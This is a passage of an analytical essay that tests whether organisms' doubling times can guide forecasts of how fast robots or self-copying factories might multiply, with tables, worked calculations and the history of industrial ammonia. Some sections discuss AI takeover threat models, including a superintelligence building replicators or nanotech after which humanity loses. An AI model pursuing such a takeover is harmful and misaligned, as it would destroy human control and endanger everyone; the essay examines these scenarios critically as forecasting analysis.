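Shortages of raw materials might slow growth sooner. One of the note's authors argued that such shortages had not held back growth before, and that a faster-growing economy would also have more labour and machinery for mining. The reader asked how much further growth that record can predict. They estimated that the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising if shortages stopped growth within the next tenfold increase. The reader thought shortages were less likely than not to stop growth within the next thousandfold increase, but wouldn't be particularly surprised if they did. Forethought thinks energy use could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so the historical record is much better evidence for growth early in an industrial explosion than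 near the end, when the biological doubling times are supposed to apply.

*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) describes a factory that would combine the output of many nanoscale fabricators, since a single one can't build a large product. Phoenix calculated the factory's power needs and its resistance to radiation damage, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself.

Finally, someone has to design and debug the system within the forecast's timeline. Phoenix judged in 2003 that engineers could already do the preliminary design of a nanofactory. More than twenty years later no one has built one, so a design on paper is a poor guide to how much work remains. A reader of Forethought's note suggested that replication would speed up debugging. Even a clumsy nanomachine that worked only in a vacuum or at liquid-nitrogen temperature could copy itself until it filled a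 beaker, and then run a billion different experiments at once. That might greatly shorten the path from a bad replicator to a good one if the machines could also report a billion results, but it wouldn't help anyone build the first replicator.

### Which authors argue for which steps

The table classifies how each case deals with each requirement. "Argues" means the author gives reasons for thinking the system could meet the requirement, whether or not the reasons are good. "Assumes" means the case depends on the system meeting the requirement, but the author gives little support for this. "Avoids" means the author built the case so that the difficulty doesn't arise, or left it to someone else to solve.

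| Case | Own inputs | Other products | Metals and electronics | Instructions | Rate at scale | Design time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | Avoids | Argues | Avoids | Argues | Argues | Argues |
| Shulman | Argues | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Argues | Assumes |
| *AI 2027* | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Assumes | Assumes |
| Forethought | Assumes | Assumes | Avoids | Argues | Argues | Avoids |
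| Yudkowsky and Soares | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues |
| Robots grown from flies | Avoids | Argues | Avoids | Assumes | Argues | Argues |
| Binder | Argues | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Argues | Avoids |

Shulman, Kokotajlo's team and Binder avoid some of these requirements by starting with industries that already make varied products out of metal and silicon, and with robots that run software. They still have to assume that AI will be good enough to control the robots. Because they start from factories, they cannot use an organism's doubling time, and they calculate that a whole economy would take months or a year to double. Anyone who starts from organisms, or from machines like them, can use the shorter doubling time but has to argue for nearly everything else.

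Only Yudkowsky and Soares argue that all six requirements can be met at biological speed, and their support is stronger for some requirements than for others. Algae are direct evidence that a tiny system can live on sunlight and simple chemicals, but the claim about design time depends on a guess that thinking can replace most testing.

Forethought leaves design time out on purpose. When a reader brought up the powers of superintelligence, one of the authors replied in the comments on Forethought's note that the doubling times of flies and rats described the ultimate limit, after a great deal of time to experiment and improve. That is a reasonable way to set a limit, but it doesn't show how fast industry might be growing five years after AI can do all human work.

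### From possible to likely

Critics object that several of these cases show something is possible and then treat it as a forecast. Grilo made this objection to Binder's calculations. A commenter on Forethought's note made it on economic grounds, arguing that if robots make labour cheap, land, energy and raw materials will become expensive because every robot needs them. Those shortages would limit growth, the commenter argued, and make the theoretical doubling rate "moot".

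One of the authors answered that the estimate already includes resources, at least implicitly, because some of the capital it counts would be used to mine materials. This is a good answer for the starting estimate of about a year, which comes from the accounts of real factories, but not for the later figure of days or weeks, which is based on how fast flies multiply and doesn't account for the price of materials such as copper.

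Critics of nanotechnology have made a similar complaint. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* opens by describing bacteria as tiny machines that take their surroundings apart molecule by molecule and turn one copy into more than a million in 20 generations. The article accepts that bacteria prove such machines are possible, but disputes how much this helps engineers, because nature had billions of years to produce bacteria and even the simplest are extremely complex. This is better evidence that building such machines is difficult than that it would take a long time, since engineers have done many things in a century that took evolution a billion years or more.

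A reader called the physicist titotal's investigation of diamond-like nanomachines largely beside the point because it didn't settle whether AI is dangerous. titotal replied that he had examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed, and that the state of the research and its technical obstacles bear directly on whether an AI could get that method working in a short time. He is right about that. Algae don't show how long the work would take, so the evidence has to come from the laboratory record or something like it.

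Forethought and Yudkowsky and Soares both distinguish what is possible from what is likely. In a comment under Forethought's note, one of its authors wrote that the discussion of materials concerned only whether explosive growth is feasible, and the note itself says that people may choose not to pursue it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that being possible in principle doesn't mean early superhuman AIs could build such technology. But a few paragraphs later they write that the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence "figures out some technology at least as powerful as nanotech", after which humanity loses. This forecast rests on their guess about how little testing would be needed, because the algae show only that the laws of physics allow such technology.

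The size of the gap depends on whether one counts the requirements a machine must meet or the possible routes to a working machine. If a proposed machine had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the six requirements, its chance of meeting all six would be only 26 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares count routes instead. They argue that engineering means finding some way to make a thing work, so a thousand designs can fail as long as one succeeds. The many hopeless flying machines of the seventeenth century and earlier didn't show that flight was impossible. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 26 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 95 per cent.

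Neither calculation is realistic, because the chances aren't independent. An AI that could solve one requirement would probably be good at the others, which raises the 26 per cent. But the routes also share their hardest problems. Diamond machines, modified algae and giant fly-grown robots would all need chips and would all have faults that appear only in operation, so if one route fails for such a reason, the others probably will too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that sceptics are often right that technologies will arrive later than optimists expect, and are wrong mainly when they say "never". If a forecast covers only the next few decades, a delay may be enough to prove the sceptics right.

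### What organisms carry that factories need not

The best reply to the objection is that the comparison also omits things that favour machines. Kokotajlo's team had already pointed out that an organism has to fit its whole factory into one body, and a long comment on Forethought's note explains why this is a disadvantage. An excavator can devote nearly all its mass to digging because it doesn't have to carry an oil refinery to make its own fuel. A person in a fight still has to carry a digestive system, when the same weight of muscle would be more useful at that moment.

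The parts of an organism share one body, so they also have to work under the same conditions. Proteins and DNA can't withstand much heat, so nothing in a cell can run hot enough to make steel. An economy can run a furnace at 1,500 °C beside a chip factory at room temperature. Machines can't heal themselves, but a broken excavator can go to a repair shop. The commenter adds that present industry wastes much of the advantage of having separate machines, because excavators sit parked most of the time between jobs. A well-coordinated AI economy could keep them working.

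Drexler had reached a similar conclusion when he abandoned free-living replicators in favor of nanofactories. In the abstract of their 2004 paper, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, he and Phoenix add that building such a replicator would be very difficult and that there would be little reason to do it.

The reply is strong enough to rule out the organism's rate as a ceiling, but it is harder to tell how much speed industry would gain. A rough estimate for *E. coli* is that its ribosomes could copy themselves in about six minutes instead of 20, roughly three times as fast, if everything else in the cell were supplied. That gain is useful but small compared with the hundredfold greater energy that the same commenter thought machinery takes to make. The commenter used the point about specialisation to argue for large factories over nanomachines.

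Animals also divide work among specialised organs, including marrow that only makes blood, yet they copy themselves far more slowly than bacteria. This doesn't refute the reply, since animals have other reasons to be slow. For example, they have to begin each copy as a single cell, whereas a new factory can receive finished machine tools on its first day. Still, it shows that specialisation alone doesn't produce fast copying. The parts also have to multiply together, and materials have to move between them.

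### Nitrogen from the air

The history of fertiliser is a test of both the objection and the reply. Plants need nitrogen but can't use nitrogen gas, which makes up most of the air. By 1888 the German researchers Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth had shown that peas and related plants get nitrogen from the air with the help of bacteria in their roots. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists found their own way to use nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in a laboratory in 1909, at about 125 millilitres an hour. The chemical company BASF opened the first factory to make ammonia this way at Oppau, Germany, in 1913.

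In 1888, nitrogen-fixing bacteria were good evidence that chemists could one day turn air into fertiliser, but nobody could have used them to predict when. It took another 25 years, and much of the last stretch went on problems that bacteria don't have. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, which was far too scarce, so BASF's chemists tested some 2,500 substances in about 6,500 trials to find a cheap one based on iron. The first steel reactors burst after about 80 hours because hot hydrogen had weakened the metal. Shorter trials would not have revealed this fault, and nobody could have predicted it by studying the bacteria. Carl Bosch solved it with a lining of soft iron.

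The Oppau factory fixed nitrogen, as bacteria do, but by an almost entirely different process. No one yet knew how the bacteria did it, and biochemists didn't get the enzyme to work outside a living cell until 1960. Bacteria fix nitrogen at soil temperature and ordinary pressure, while Oppau needed roughly 500 °C, 200 atmospheres, hydrogen made with coal, and heavy steel vessels.

BASF had the advantage that the reply describes. It used separate machines to make the hydrogen, compress the gases and combine them, under conditions that would destroy any cell. By 1914 its Oppau plant was producing 20 tonnes of ammonia a day. A year's output at that rate contained about as much nitrogen as bacteria fix in a year in 40,000 hectares of clover.

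The bacteria's own growth rate would have been useless for forecasting the industry. Root bacteria can double in a few hours in the laboratory. The world now makes roughly 180 million tonnes of ammonia a year, about 25,000 times Oppau's rate in 1914, or one doubling every seven and a half years. Demand set most of that pace, since farmers can use only so much fertiliser, so the figure doesn't show how fast engineers could have expanded production. But chemists, who outdid bacteria at making ammonia, never tried to build a plant that could copy itself. Even with unlimited demand, a company would have had to order steel, compressors and coal from other industries to expand.

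Ammonia is also an example chosen in hindsight from cases where engineers succeeded. People have known for well over a century that the same bacteria fix nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but no large factory works that way yet.

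## How much the biological number changes a forecast

Even if robots could one day double as fast as flies, their growth would probably start much more slowly. An illustrative example shows how much the slow and fast periods each contribute to a forecast, though none of the forecasters uses exactly these numbers. It starts with 100,000 robots that can do all the work of building more robots and ends with ten billion, slightly more than one for every person on Earth.

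The example's starting number of robots is realistic, but the example begins only when robots can run factories, and today's robots are far less capable. Epoch AI estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 for 2026, so total production should pass 100,000 in 2027. But more than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, data production and research.

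### From 100,000 robots to ten billion

The stock has to grow 100,000-fold, which takes

$$\log_2\frac{10^{10}}{10^{5}} \approx 16.6 \text{ doublings}.$$

Growth that takes about 17 years at a constant doubling time of one year would take 1.9 years at the rat's six weeks, and 33 days at a doubling time of two days, which is close to the fruit fly's.

*How quickly could robots scale up?* makes the same calculation for yearly output. If output doubles annually, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years. Tesla's car production grew faster than that in many years. The article's guess is that superintelligence could make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past, which would cut the 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5.

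Constant rates exaggerate the importance of biology, because Forethought expects robots to start at about one doubling a year and speed up as they become cheaper to make. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the experience-curve figure for the whole economy. The total time is then

$$3 + \frac{3}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{1.6}{32} \approx 5.9 \text{ years}.$$

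| Doublings | Length of each | Years elapsed at the end | Robots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 year | 3.0 | 800,000 |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 6.4 million |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 51 million |
| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 410 million |
| 13–15 | 23 days | 5.8 | 3.3 billion |
| 16–16.6 | 11 days | 5.9 | 10 billion |

If the doubling time cannot fall below one eighth of a year (about six and a half weeks, close to the rat's figure), the total rises from 5.9 years to 6.2. A two-day limit, based on the fly, would not change the total, because the robots reach ten billion while still doubling every 11 days. Choosing the rat over the fly therefore adds only about four months.

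The early doublings take up most of the time. Each row of the table lasts half as long as the one before, so even an endless series of rows would add up to only six years, twice the length of the first. The robots spend three years growing from 100,000 to 800,000, and a biological limit can't affect those years. (If the growth rate rose smoothly instead of in steps, the total would be 4.2 years without the limit and 4.7 with it.)

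The next table varies both the limit and the speed at which growth accelerates. It gives the total time in years.

| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | No limit | Limit of 2 days | Limit of 1/8 year | Limit of 1/2 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.8 |

The biological limit matters most if costs fall very quickly. In the top row, the rat-like limit adds a year and a half to a two-year forecast, but in the bottom row it adds nothing. A limit of half a year matters in every row, and is close to the limit Binder's tables imply for present methods. Machine tools and steel would set that limit, and organisms provide no evidence about either.

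Other inputs also have a larger effect than the choice between a fly and a rat. Without a limit, the total time is proportional to the first doubling time, so starting at three years instead of one would lengthen 5.9 years to almost 18. Wear would also lengthen the total. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and probably go through two engines and three transmissions. The article assumes that a robot lasts three years on average. If a third of the robots wore out each year, and the one-year doubling time did not already allow for this, reaching ten billion would take nine and a quarter years.

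Existing industry could shorten the slow stage. Epoch AI considers a case where demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and only human engineers and workers are available to meet it. Building factories would take much of 2028, but Epoch AI thinks industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The example has only 800,000 robots after three years. If outside help halved the time for the first three doublings, the total would fall to 4.4 years. That would save more than four times as much time as the rat-like limit adds.

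The biological number matters more to anyone who has to react near the end. The stock grows from one billion to ten billion robots in about 57 days without a limit, but in five months with the rat-like limit. Growing from ten billion to the hundred trillion robots that Forethought estimates the Earth could power would take 20 months at the rat-like limit, but less than two months if the doubling time can fall to two days.

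### Starting at biological speed

In takeover arguments based on microscopic replicators, growth has no slow stage. An AI would first design the replicator, which would then multiply at something like an organism's rate from the start. The total time is the design time plus the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings.

Ten billion robots of 70 kilograms each have a total mass of 700 million tonnes. Starting from one gram, replicators would need about 49 doublings to reach that mass. This takes 49 days at one doubling a day, 99 days at one every two days, and 5.7 years at one every six weeks, the rat's doubling time. In this case, the choice of organism determines whether growth takes weeks or years.

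Once the doubling time is a few days, however, design time affects the forecast more than the exact doubling time does. For the fly-grown robots proposed under Forethought's note, a doubling time of three days instead of one would add about 100 days to the growth period, while a second year of design research would add 365 days to the forecast.

An AI might work on factories and replicators at the same time. If the factories grew as in the first example, replicators doubling every two days would reach the same mass first only if the AI finished designing them within about five and a half years. If the design took longer, there would already be enough ordinary robots to build the laboratories for it.

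A forecast can start with a short doubling time without taking it from an organism. Another commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* argued that most manufacturing processes speed up in proportion as machines get smaller. Assuming a fourfold reduction in size, fairly clumsy hardware, and software as clever as a human machinist, the commenter estimated that a self-reproducing robot could double in five weeks, which is faster than rats double. At that rate, the 16.6 doublings in the first example would take 1.6 years. The commenter expected a billion robots in about five years, but 30 doublings from a single robot would take 2.9 years, so the longer figure presumably allows for development or delays.

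Skipping the slow stage would also remove most of the warning time. In the factory example, the number of robots would stay below a million for three years. Replicators that doubled every two days would grow from a thousandth of their final mass to their full mass in 20 days.

### Three probabilities

Organisms can also enter a forecast as part of a prior. Take the claim that industrial production will be doubling every week by 2050. For this to happen, physics must allow a general industry, including its chip factories, to double that fast. Someone must also engineer such an industry by 2050, and growth must reach that speed before shortages or political decisions stop it. The probability of the whole claim is

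$$P = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{engineered} \mid \text{possible}) \times P(\text{reached} \mid \text{engineered}).$$

Each factor is conditional on the earlier conditions, so the three do not have to be independent. The values below are made up to represent an advocate and a sceptic.

| Factor | Advocate | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible for a general industry | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
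| Engineered by 2050 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Reached before resources or policy stop growth | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| All three | 38% | 1.5% | 25 |

Evidence from organisms bears mainly on the first factor, and only partially, because no organism runs a general industry. Suppose the sceptic would have given that factor 0.25 without knowing about fast-growing organisms. Learning about them doubles the final probability from 0.75 to 1.5 per cent. Certainty that week-long doublings are possible would raise it to only 3 per cent. If the sceptic instead accepted the advocate's value for engineering, it would rise to 9 per cent.

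Kokotajlo and titotal's disagreement about replicators was also mainly about the second factor. Organisms make engineering a little easier, since designers can borrow parts from them, but most of the evidence on that factor has to come from laboratories and AI progress.

The third factor depends on how much growth must happen before doublings take less than a week. If robots start at one doubling a year, their growth rate has to double six times, which shortens the doubling time to 5.7 days. The table shows how many robots there would be by then and how much power it would take to double that number. It assumes each robot weighs 70 kilograms and takes 100 megajoules per kilogram to make, the energy figure a commenter on Forethought's note gave for industrial machinery.

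| Doublings of the stock before the growth rate doubles | Robots when doublings first take less than a week | Power needed to build the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 million | 0.09 terawatts |
| 3 | 26 billion | 370 terawatts, about 18 times present human energy use |
| 5 | 107 trillion | 1.5 million terawatts, over seven times the sunlight reaching the Earth |

The bottom row is impossible unless each robot takes far less energy to make. Robots are likely to take somewhat less energy to make as they become cheaper, but Binder found little room for savings in smelting metals, so most of the reduction would have to come from lighter robots or different materials. Someone who expects costs to fall slowly should therefore give the third factor a low value, even if a fly's doubling time is physically possible for machines.

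Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a 2023 review of arguments, is more optimistic about resources at lower growth rates. It estimates that energy use could grow 1,000-fold and that cities could cover about 100 times as much land. It also considers the argument that earlier accelerations, such as the agricultural revolution, did not last very long, but finds this less convincing after examining land and energy in detail. Binder adds in AI Frontiers that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would do little to slow growth.

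The effect of policy is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks strict regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that governments and companies would have strong reasons to avoid such regulation. Demand could also weaken. Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Tenfold growth is only 3.3 doublings, so growth far beyond that would need another purpose, such as military competition or luxuries that people can't afford today.

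Weighing all its arguments, Epoch AI put the odds of annual growth of at least 30 per cent this century at about even, or perhaps slightly better. At 30 per cent, output doubles in 2.6 years. Anyone who accepts those odds should consider week-long doublings by 2050 much less likely, because they require far faster growth sooner. The comparison is rough, since the review covers economic output and the claim concerns physical production. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, which makes full automation more likely but has less effect on energy and material limits. Even so, the advocate's 38 per cent looks high.

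### Which growth rates to compare

A forecaster who wants a prior for the growth rate itself has to choose a reference class. For the same 100,000-fold growth, that choice can change the answer by a factor of a thousand, as the final column shows.

| Comparison | Measured growth | Doubling time | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 9% in 2025 | 8 years | 134 years |
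| Solar capacity | 27.2% in 2025 | 2.9 years | 48 years |
| US aircraft production, 1939–44 | 45-fold in five years | 11 months | 15 years |
| Humanoid robot shipments | 3.1-fold in 2026 (projected) | 7 months | 10 years |
| US wartime tank production | 4.5-fold a year | 5.6 months | 7.7 years |
| Rats | Good conditions | 6 weeks | 1.9 years |
| Fruit flies | Laboratory at 25 °C | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

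The robot figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. The total stock grew 9 per cent, which implies a doubling time of about eight years, longer than the six years Forethought gave for the most recent doubling.

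Solar power has also grown more slowly than the two-year doubling that Forethought cites as a precedent. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026) reports that the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, after adding 511 gigawatts that year. Capacity takes about four times as long to double as a one-year energy payback would allow, because people use the electricity for other things and because buyers, land and grid connections limit how many panels get built. The growth of successful products is therefore a poor guide to how fast a self-copying industry could grow, but it does reveal delays that payback calculations leave out.

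Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, but from a very small base. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for much of the growth. Epoch AI considers the current pace anomalous and trusts the figure for four-legged robots more. Production of those doubles about every ten months. Both kinds of robot are built with parts from a much larger economy, so neither rate measures self-replication.

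Wartime production is a better comparison for the early years, because governments and companies would be trying to expand as fast as they could. In the cases that Epoch AI finds most comparable, a sudden rise in demand increased the yearly growth multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same increase applied to present trends would give doubling times of 10 to 16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones, and 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. Starting from almost nothing takes longer. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, even with huge government investment.

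One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* used American aircraft production to suggest that a wartime effort could raise robot production from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years, a 100,000-fold increase, or tenfold a year. Aircraft production rose from 2,141 in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, only a 45-fold increase, and grew by 12 per cent in 1944. The article's author also noted that the wartime economy had not quite sustained tenfold yearly growth. Converting car factories gives one large gain, but further growth then depends on building new plants.

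The same commenter suggested that if superintelligence ran the whole process, the slowest plausible pace would be about five times that of wartime growth, and the limits of physics or biology would set the fastest. At five times the growth rate of wartime aircraft production, 100,000-fold growth would take three years. At the fly's growth rate, it would take six weeks. Growth could be slower than the wartime-based estimate, because the commenter also assumed that governments would waive their rules.

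Data on how fast factories can make more factories is the best comparison for the early doublings, because it covers the materials and equipment that robots would need. Wartime production helps to show how quickly people could put that capacity to use. Organisms are the only reference class whose members copy themselves, but their rates become relevant only once machines can make almost everything they need and are small or simple enough to copy quickly. In the main example, that could happen only after most of the timeline has passed.
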